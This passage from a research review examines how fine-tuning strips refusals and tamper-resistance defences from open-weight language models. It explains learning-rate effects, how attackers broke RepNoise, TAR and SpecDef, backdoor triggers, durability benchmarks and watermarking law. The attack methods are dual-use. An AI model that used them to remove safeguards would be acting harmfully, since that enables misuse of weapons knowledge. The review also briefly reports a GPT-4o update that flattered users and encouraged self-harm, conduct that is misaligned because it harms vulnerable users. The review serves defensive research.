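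| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Alpaca probably has this effect because nearly all its answers do what the instruction asks. Fine-tuning on them makes the model more willing to comply in general, and almost none of the examples teach it to refuse. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

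The team then raised the learning rate to 5e-5 and cut the batch size from 128 to 64, 32 or 16. Higher rates and smaller batches generally produced more harmful answers, which the team attributed to larger and less stable updates. But an epoch in batches of 16 also takes eight times as many steps as one in batches of 128. Combined with the higher rate, this made the learning rate summed over all steps about 20 times as large. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of larger, less stable updates from the effect of more training.

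Training for more epochs didn't consistently make the model more harmful. The team suggested that an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that another study found the opposite trend, and that researchers usually run such experiments once, with one configuration. It lists the learning rate among the settings they have mostly left unexplored.

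*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), one of the few direct tests, fine-tuned models on harmless examples selected for their tendency to weaken refusals. Above a learning rate of 5e-5, harmfulness rose and then levelled off. The paper suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution.

Openly harmful data remove refusals much faster than Alpaca does. In the 2023 experiments, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers to 50%, and training on a hundred raised it to 80%. An adversary who wants to remove refusals therefore has little need for Alpaca or a high learning rate. The Alpaca results matter mainly for ordinary users, who may release a less safe model without realising it.

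Those users can mix examples of refusals into their data, but this only partly restores the model's safety. Adding 500 such examples to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better.

They can also test the finished model with harmful requests, although a malicious fine-tuner can defeat that check. The 2023 team trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of plain requests, but to 63.3% of requests followed by three nonsense words.

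### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with standard settings, then searched for a better combination of learning rate, batch size, number of batches per step and number of epochs. They also tried averaging the weights during training. A GPT-4 model graded the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

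| Data | Method | Unsafe answers | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Standard settings | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings found | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.1% | 5.38 |
| Dolly | Standard settings | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 |

Better settings more than halved the number of unsafe answers on both data sets. They also improved the model's ordinary answers on Dolly but made them slightly worse on Alpaca, so some of the safety improvement on Alpaca may have come from the model learning less.

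These percentages aren't comparable with those from 2023. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. By that measure, a rambling but harmless answer with no refusal counts as unsafe, and an answer that apologises before giving dangerous instructions counts as safe.

Kim and colleagues also trained the low-rate models for more epochs, to check that a low learning rate didn't protect refusals merely by slowing the training. At 5e-5, the share of unsafe answers stayed high however long training lasted, but at a lower rate it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% as training continued, with similar or better answer quality. The bowl model can't explain this, because in it, further training on the same data only moves the weights further from where the publisher left them. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high rate pushes the model out of a "safety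 basin", a region of weights in which it still refuses, and that a low rate lets it settle without leaving.

Their test with random noise supports the idea that refusals are unusually fragile. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the weights, refusals disappeared while answer quality declined only slowly. Random pushes during an Alpaca run at 2e-4 would move a typical weight by about the same amount, according to the earlier estimate, so a high-rate run could destroy refusals even if its movement were pure noise. Refusals were also lost at 2e-5, where the estimated movement is only a tenth as large, which suggests that training on Alpaca pushes the weights in directions that affect refusals.

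The choice of data made a bigger difference than any setting. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from ORCA, a set built from GPT-4's explanations, the model gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the requests, and its answers to ordinary requests were slightly better than after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled a set of safety examples more than Alpaca or Dolly did, but the resemblance was too slight to explain the result.

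It is also unclear why weight averaging works so well. After each step, the method updates the average by the rule

average ← μ · average + (1 − μ) · current weights,

where μ is a constant, and 0.25 gave the best balance in one comparison. Kim and colleagues say the average retains knowledge from the original model. But by this formula, the original weights' share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps, so the result should be close to an average of the last few steps. Such an average would smooth out noise, which might be part of the explanation.

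Better settings helped much less against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the model with standard settings gave harmful answers to 57.5% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 48.9% for the best settings and 37.3% for weight averaging. The model with the best settings also answered fewer harmless prompts written in the same style, 75% compared with 80%, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing more often in general.

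By contrast, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of safety as inevitable and derives theoretical limits on the trade-off. Both views could be right. Fine-tuning may always reduce safety somewhat, but with careful settings the loss looks much smaller than the early experiments suggested.

The lost refusals may also still be in the model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, and interprets this as a sign that safety behaviour moves to less influential parts of the weights. If so, a user may be able to restore the refusals, just as a backdoor that was only suppressed may return.

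### RepNoise and the rates its designers tested

Because ordinary refusals are easy to remove, several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. In 2024, Domenic Rosati and co-authors proposed Representation Noising (RepNoise), which is meant to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. It trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce activations close to random noise in every layer. In the original tests, the defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

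RepNoise's designers tested it mainly at learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5, and acknowledged that high rates could break the defence. The tested rates stop just below what counts as high for full fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation because a publisher can't prevent an attacker from using higher rates.

Qi and colleagues found that RepNoise was unreliable even at learning rates its designers had tested. The designers' training program always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times, the worst run at a learning rate of 6e-5 or 8e-5 made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. With the same data and settings, a widely used Hugging Face training program broke the defence more consistently than the designers' program did.

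RepNoise probably didn't remove the harmful information either. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, some of them chosen from Alpaca, restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions, and those examples couldn't have taught it the answers.

### Why a gentler schedule broke TAR

TAR, or Tamper Attack Resistance, is the safeguard mentioned earlier that failed against a recipe with warm-up and decay. Its designers mainly used it to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. They first trained the model to turn its internal representation of that material into noise, then simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. They tested the model against 28 attacks and reported that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

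Qi and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B that had been trained with TAR to lose dangerous biological knowledge. The defended model scored about 25% on a set of multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. When they repeated three of the original attacks five times each, every attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the original model's score. Two of these attacks had appeared completely unsuccessful in the TAR paper.

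The original attack gave erratic results and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues kept the same peak learning rate but lengthened the warm-up and replaced the constant rate with cosine decay. With this schedule, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. The decay also roughly halved the total learning rate, so neither a higher peak nor more total training can explain the improvement.

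Under the original schedules, the gradient became enormous within the first few steps and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that large updates then damaged the model too badly for the attack to work. The longer warm-up kept the early updates small, and the loss fell smoothly.

Adam complicates this explanation because it doesn't necessarily take a large step when the gradient is large. The damage may come from steps of normal size where the loss is very steep. Adam's running average of squared gradients could also stall the attack. If the first gradient were a thousand times the usual size, Adam would still limit steps to about 3% of the learning rate after 700 steps, unless the training program capped large gradients.

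Whatever the exact mechanism, TAR shows that the learning-rate schedule can matter more than the peak rate. RepNoise's protection is limited at high rates, whereas TAR's depended on the attacker's training being unstable and failed when the attacker trained more gently. A publisher who tested TAR only at increasingly high learning rates could have concluded that its protection was getting stronger. The effect of warm-up also depends on the behaviour. In the earlier test of a model that began inserting "McDonald" after fine-tuning, warm-up also worked against whoever had planted the behaviour, but in that case it made the user's model cleaner.

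LoRA also broke TAR, as TAR's designers had already reported. But only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main results gave the average over all 28. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the average was a poor measure of security.

TAR's side effects were large too. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after the second version of the defence.

| Measure | Original | With TAR |
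|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The defended model often replied with nonsense to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the training that installed the safeguard had weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

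### SpecDef makes training unstable on purpose

If TAR's strength came from instability, a publisher could try to guarantee that instability. Rosati and colleagues (2026) analyse SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), which does this by raising the curvature of the loss. Higher curvature lowers the highest stable learning rate, so SpecDef can push that limit below the rates at which training has any effect. According to the paper, many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about 1e-6.

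A toy network with two weights shows how this works. Its output is b × a × x, with a = 2 and b = 1, so it doubles its input. Multiplying a by 10,000 and dividing b by 10,000 leaves the output unchanged but makes it extremely sensitive to changes in b.

| | a | b | Output for x = 1 | Output after b rises by 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00002 |
| After | 20,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 2.2 |

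The same small step now changes the output 10,000 times as much. The curvature along b is 100 million times higher, and the highest stable rate for plain gradient descent is lower by the same factor.

SpecDef applies this idea to whole tables of weights. A table W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Any table can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α to give a new list Σ̃, then adds a second layer that cancels the change:

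W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ

C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

Multiplying the two gives CW′ = W, so the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding. In most experiments, Rosati and colleagues scaled the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one percentage point. Preparing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

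### SpecDef and earlier defences at different rates

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences on the same kind of biology questions, using five learning rates from 1e-6 to 3e-5. They recorded how many fine-tuning steps each model took to score above 60%. The table shows three defences at four of those rates.

| Defence | 1e-6 | 5e-6 | 1e-5 | 3e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Held at 47% | Failed after 40 steps | Failed after 30 | Failed after 33 |
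| TAR | Held at 31% | Failed after 126 steps | Failed after 66 | Failed after 66 |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |

Seven of the ten earlier defences withstood all 510 steps of fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, 1e-6, so a designer who tested only at that rate could have declared most of them durable. All ten failed at 3e-5, an ordinary rate for full fine-tuning.

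SpecDef's models collapsed within about ten steps at every learning rate. They scored 17–20%, worse than guessing, and their perplexity at least doubled. The researchers count this as a success because the attacker ends up with a useless model.

The multiplier has to be large, however, and a moderate one can help the attacker. In a separate test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers at 1e-6. Without SpecDef, the model took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 0.6. With α at 10,000, the average score passed 0.6 after 13 steps, although at least one of the three runs diverged. Gradients are larger in a steeper network, so training speeds up until it becomes unstable. Every run collapsed with harmfulness near zero only when α was one million. A publisher who chose the multiplier from the biology test would have made the refusals easier to remove.

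SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A customer couldn't train the model to write legal letters or use a new language, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights. Someone who distrusted the publisher couldn't use fine-tuning to remove embedded behaviours either, so a malicious publisher could presumably use SpecDef to protect a backdoor.

### The cost of undoing SpecDef

An attacker who spots SpecDef's added layers can combine each one with its neighbour and recover the original weights. The paper acknowledges this and proves that hiding the layers better wouldn't provide security, so SpecDef does nothing to hide them.

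According to the paper's Theorem 8, an attacker can reduce a defended network's largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) by splitting each of its n layers into k, which adds at most (k − 1)n layers. For example, three layers that each stretch their input by a factor of 100 have the same combined effect as one that stretches it by a factor of a million, but they are far easier to train. The model grows in proportion to k, so the resources the attack needs grow linearly with model size.

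A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the network, a defence must change the weight matrices to raise curvature without limit. The attack therefore works against every defence of this class, including future ones.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all the layers of SmolLM2-360M, a small model with refusals, and measured the resources needed to undo the defence. Undoing it required a model about four times as large when α was 100,000, six times when it was one million and ten times when it was ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A home computer with a good graphics card can still handle that. The same tenfold growth would be an obstacle for someone attacking a much larger model on a small budget, but not for a government or a large company. The researchers recommend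 the method only against accidental misuse.

Rescaling can also make a model easier to attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, trained a small BERT model to lose its ability to do one task, then rescaled some of its weights without changing any of its answers. Relearning the task took 280 steps before rescaling and 25 after, though they made this comparison only once. They report that rescaling can erase the apparent resistance of a model whose publisher filtered dangerous material out of its pretraining data.

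In one experiment, multiplying the inputs to the trainable layer by s has exactly the same effect on plain gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by s². A rate of 1e-5 can therefore change one model slightly and another drastically, even if the two give identical answers before fine-tuning. When a publisher reports that a safeguard survived a certain rate, the result applies to one parameterization of the model, and an attacker can choose another.

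### Six defences under longer training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β, then fine-tuned every defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The six defences did not include RepNoise or TAR.

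| Defence | What it trains the model to do |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Keep refusing when its internal activity is disturbed |
| VAA | Keep refusing when its weights are disturbed, with extra attention to the weakest examples |
| SAM-unlearning | Stay unlikely to give harmful answers after small changes to the weights |
| Booster | Learn little from a simulated step of harmful training |
| CTRAP | Break down on ordinary conversation after a simulated harmful step |
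| SDD | Answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that harmful training damages its other abilities |

The first four defences are designed to stop the model from learning to be harmful. CTRAP and SDD don't block that learning, but are designed so that harmful fine-tuning also badly degrades the model's general abilities.

All the runs used LoRA, with warm-up and cosine decay, and lasted three epochs. A separate model rated the answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how useful they would be to the person asking. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.52.

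On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model after the same training. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

Some attacks damaged the model's abilities, which Zloczower and colleagues measured with 600 multiple-choice questions. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

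| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.39 | 45% | 54% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.52 | 57% | 50% |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.24 | 46% | 26% |
| VAA, Zephyr | Below 0.07 | 43% | 38% |

With Vaccine, the attack made Llama-2 both more harmful and more capable, the best possible result for an attacker. CTRAP caused some of the intended damage, but the model kept most of its ability. VAA left Qwen3 scoring near chance, so the attacker gained little.

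VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception to the pattern. Its harmfulness rose slightly but never exceeded 0.07 at any of the three rates. However, VAA also reduced the share of questions Zephyr answered correctly before the attack from 66% to 43%. It didn't protect the other three models nearly as well, so it is hard to know whether a publisher could rely on it for a new model.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences fail because each one protects the model against only a limited disturbance or a short simulated attack, and enough training changes the weights more than the designer prepared for. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and each combination of model, defence and learning rate had only one run.

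The three learning rates were 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4, all low for LoRA, so most of the defences failed under fairly gentle training that lasted long enough. Nobody has reported whether VAA would still protect Zephyr at 1e-3, ten times the highest rate tested.

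## What a publisher can rely on after release

A publisher has to choose its safeguards before release, but a fine-tuner can then keep trying different data, learning rates, schedules and lengths of training until something works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

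Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a publisher can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. How difficult it needs to be depends on what the embedded behaviour is for.

### Adversaries and ordinary users

Refusals must meet the hardest requirement, because one person who removes them can upload the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Refusals meant to stop deliberate misuse therefore have to survive the most capable adversary. If the aim is only to keep a business from accidentally shipping an unsafe chatbot, they just have to survive ordinary fine-tuning, and careful training settings can help with that.

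A publisher can partly rely on fingerprints. A company that breaches a licence has a reason to erase the fingerprint, but it may not know that one exists, or may fine-tune only to improve its product. A fingerprint is still useful to the publisher if it catches half of the violators, whereas refusals that stop half of the people seeking help with a weapon are much less reassuring.

How far a publisher can rely on a watermark depends on who is reading the text. A teacher may face a student who wants to hide the use of a model, and that student can also paraphrase the text without changing the model's weights. A company that wants to keep machine-written pages out of its training data mostly faces people who aren't hiding anything, so it only needs a watermark that survives ordinary fine-tuning. Many of the watermarks described earlier don't survive even that.

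### A sound durability test

Each row of this table gives one thing a test should vary or measure, and an earlier result that shows what can go wrong when a test leaves it out.

| Part of the test | What to do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at the usual rate and raise it until training becomes unstable | Seven of ten defences held at 1e-6, but all ten failed at 3e-5 |
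| Schedule | Try a constant rate, and warm-up with decay | TAR looked strong until attackers used a longer warm-up |
| Random seed | Repeat each run and report the worst result | RepNoise failed when the examples came in a different order |
| Method | Use both full fine-tuning and LoRA | Watermarks that survived LoRA faded under full fine-tuning |
| Data | Use broad text, narrow text and data aimed at the behaviour | Pirate answers removed backdoors that normal answers didn't |
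| Length | Continue after the behaviour first disappears | Some backdoors returned during clean training |
| Ability | Measure several skills throughout the run | A ruined model can look like a successful removal |
| Control | Put a model without the behaviour through the same runs | The rate that removed one backdoor also ruined a clean model |

For a refusal defence, the control should be the version with ordinary refusals and no added protection.

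The tester should summarise the results separately for attacks by adversaries and fine-tuning by ordinary users. For adversaries, the tester should report the saved model in which the behaviour is weakest, among those that keep, say, 90% of their original ability, because an adversary can choose that model too, at least when the behaviour is easy to check. For ordinary users, the tester should report how often the behaviour survives common recipes such as Stanford's.

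Six learning rates, two schedules, three seeds, two methods and three data sets make 216 runs, or 432 with the control. Stanford's original Alpaca run cost under $100. At that price, the whole test would cost at most about $43,000 for a model with seven billion weights. That is a lot for a university group proposing a new watermark but little for a company that trains such models. A guided search needs fewer runs because it uses early results to choose the next settings.

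### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that testing a model only before and after an attack hides how long it resisted. They fine-tuned 11 models on biology texts for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test, they calculated

tamper resistance = safety × capability.

Safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score, called the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve. The published scores are between 0 and 1, so they are effectively averages over the run.

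Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, while their safety drops suddenly from 0.75 to 0.35, at step 50 in one and step 400 in the other. Both end with a tamper resistance of 0.21, but their averages over the run are 0.23 and 0.40 respectively. Unlike the final score, the integral reflects how long safety lasted. That matters less against an adversary, who can easily train for another 350 steps. The integral is more informative about ordinary users, whose runs are often short.

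Multiplying safety by capability prevents a model that has lost its capability from scoring well. TAR's safety was high, but its capability had collapsed, so it came last with 0.145.

The top score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection against fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may have made it robust. It may also have scored well because the formula gives a higher score to any model that is bad at hazardous biology, even if nobody removed that knowledge. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, scored higher than Qwen3 4B.

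The comparison lacks a proper control, which would help separate these explanations. The three defended models are versions of Llama 3, while the undefended baseline is Llama 3.1. The best defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321 against 0.316 for the baseline. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size, the baseline's score changed by 0.022, more than four times that lead. Each general or biology test also had only 100 questions. All the main runs used full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2e-5, and the benchmark can't show what happens at a high rate, under LoRA or after 500 steps.

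*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models against nine kinds of attack, with 40 combinations of training settings for each pair of model and attack. For each pair, it reports the most harmful result among the attacked models that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general-knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

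The limit on lost ability is important because a model that has lost too much ability might agree to help with something dangerous but give useless instructions. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on the general test, compared with 59% originally.

Hossain and colleagues also compared a strong attack with a weak one, which lasted at most 64 steps and used only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning a defence called Booster to resist the weak attack cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, no defence tuned in this way kept harmfulness below 0.82. Booster could therefore help a business with a few harmful examples in its data, but it would hardly slow an adversary.

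Hossain and colleagues mostly tested models with up to eight billion weights, although smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion found them just as vulnerable. Their experiments cover only refusals, and TamperTest covers only hazardous knowledge, so publishers who embed watermarks or fingerprints still depend mainly on tests by the designers. That is a concern because, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, designers of refusal defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

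### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A publisher can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that fine-tuning has nothing to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

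Their filter first checked each document for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed immediately. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all the rest. In a milder version, they also ran the suspicious documents from the last stage of training through a small language model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did about as well on tests of general ability as the one trained on unfiltered data.

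The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The models still resisted, and the researchers estimate that the models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as those with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back the hazardous knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

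The learning rate was 2e-5 for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. If it stayed constant, the rates over 10,000 steps add up to 0.2, more than the total for an Alpaca run at ten times Stanford's rate. The attack was therefore long, but its learning rate was not high. A higher rate might teach the missing facts faster, but the attacker would still need suitable data, which may be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data set they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make.

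A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but combining fine-tuning with information in the prompt defeated every defence tested. The models were also weak for their size, and the tests used multiple-choice and fill-in questions, so the results may not hold for a modern model that can plan laboratory work. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reported that rescaling the weights can erase a filtered model's apparent resistance.

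O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

Leaving unwanted knowledge out of a model can't replace a watermark or fingerprint, because both depend on the model having a distinctive habit that someone can detect. Ignorance of virology, for example, doesn't distinguish one publisher's model from another's, and it can't be detected in text about other subjects.

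### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

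Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, points out that the duty applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than to models on their own. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must therefore make sure the chatbot's output is marked, even if fine-tuning has erased the publisher's watermark.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet the duty. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* on 20 July 2026. Companies that sign the code must add an imperceptible watermark to plain text longer than 200 tokens, and a single layer of marking is enough. The code only encourages model publishers to provide watermarking, and it describes model watermarking as added while the model generates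 text, a step that users of open weights can skip.

The stricter *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) would have required open-weight publishers to put marks in the weights during training. Its glossary described the security of such marks as "inherently limited" because the model has to contain the watermarking key in some form. That understates the problem, since a fine-tuner can erase a watermark without finding the key.

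The final code dropped this requirement. It requires most companies to prohibit users from removing metadata, the labels attached to a file, but open-source publishers only have to mention in their documentation that users should leave it in place. The code's robustness tests cover changes to the content, such as paraphrasing and translation, and attacks on the mark. They don't mention fine-tuning the model, so a watermark could pass all of them and still disappear after an afternoon of training.

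California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The act covers providers with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. Providers that license their systems must require licensees by contract to keep the marking working. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

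This assumes that the provider can find out about the change and that losing the licence will matter to the licensee. Both are plausible for a company with a contract and a public product. Someone who downloaded the weights anonymously can keep using them, but from 2027 the amendment also bars websites that host models from knowingly offering systems that lack the required marks.

### One layer among several, or false confidence?

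The case for embedded marks is that most people never try to remove them. A watermark that identifies a tenth of machine-written text, with few false alarms, gives a platform information it wouldn't otherwise have. A fingerprint can support a legal claim alongside contracts and server records. Neither has to work every time or on its own to be useful. Bontcheva and colleagues also accept that one technique is usually not enough, and require two layers for most files that can carry metadata.

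Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Watermarks, fingerprints and refusals all depend on the same weights, so one fine-tuning run at a high learning rate could weaken all three. A publisher that counts them as three separate protections overestimates its security. Metadata and access controls on a hosted service fail in other ways, and if the pretraining data was filtered, a fine-tuner at least has to find the missing material.

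The main objection to embedded marks is that people may read too much into a negative result. Suppose a teacher has 200 essays, half written by people and half by a fine-tuned model. The detector catches the model's watermark 22% of the time and has a 5% false positive rate, so it flags 22 machine-written essays and 5 human ones. Of the 173 essays it doesn't flag, 78 are machine-written. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay came from the model only from 50% to 45%. A flag is much more informative, but it isn't proof, because an attacker can forge a watermark.

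False confidence is more dangerous with refusals, because a publisher might release a model it would otherwise have kept private and discover the mistake only after people had copies. The better policy is to test the model with its refusals removed and base the release decision on what that version can do. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, starting with limited access, so that the publisher can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.
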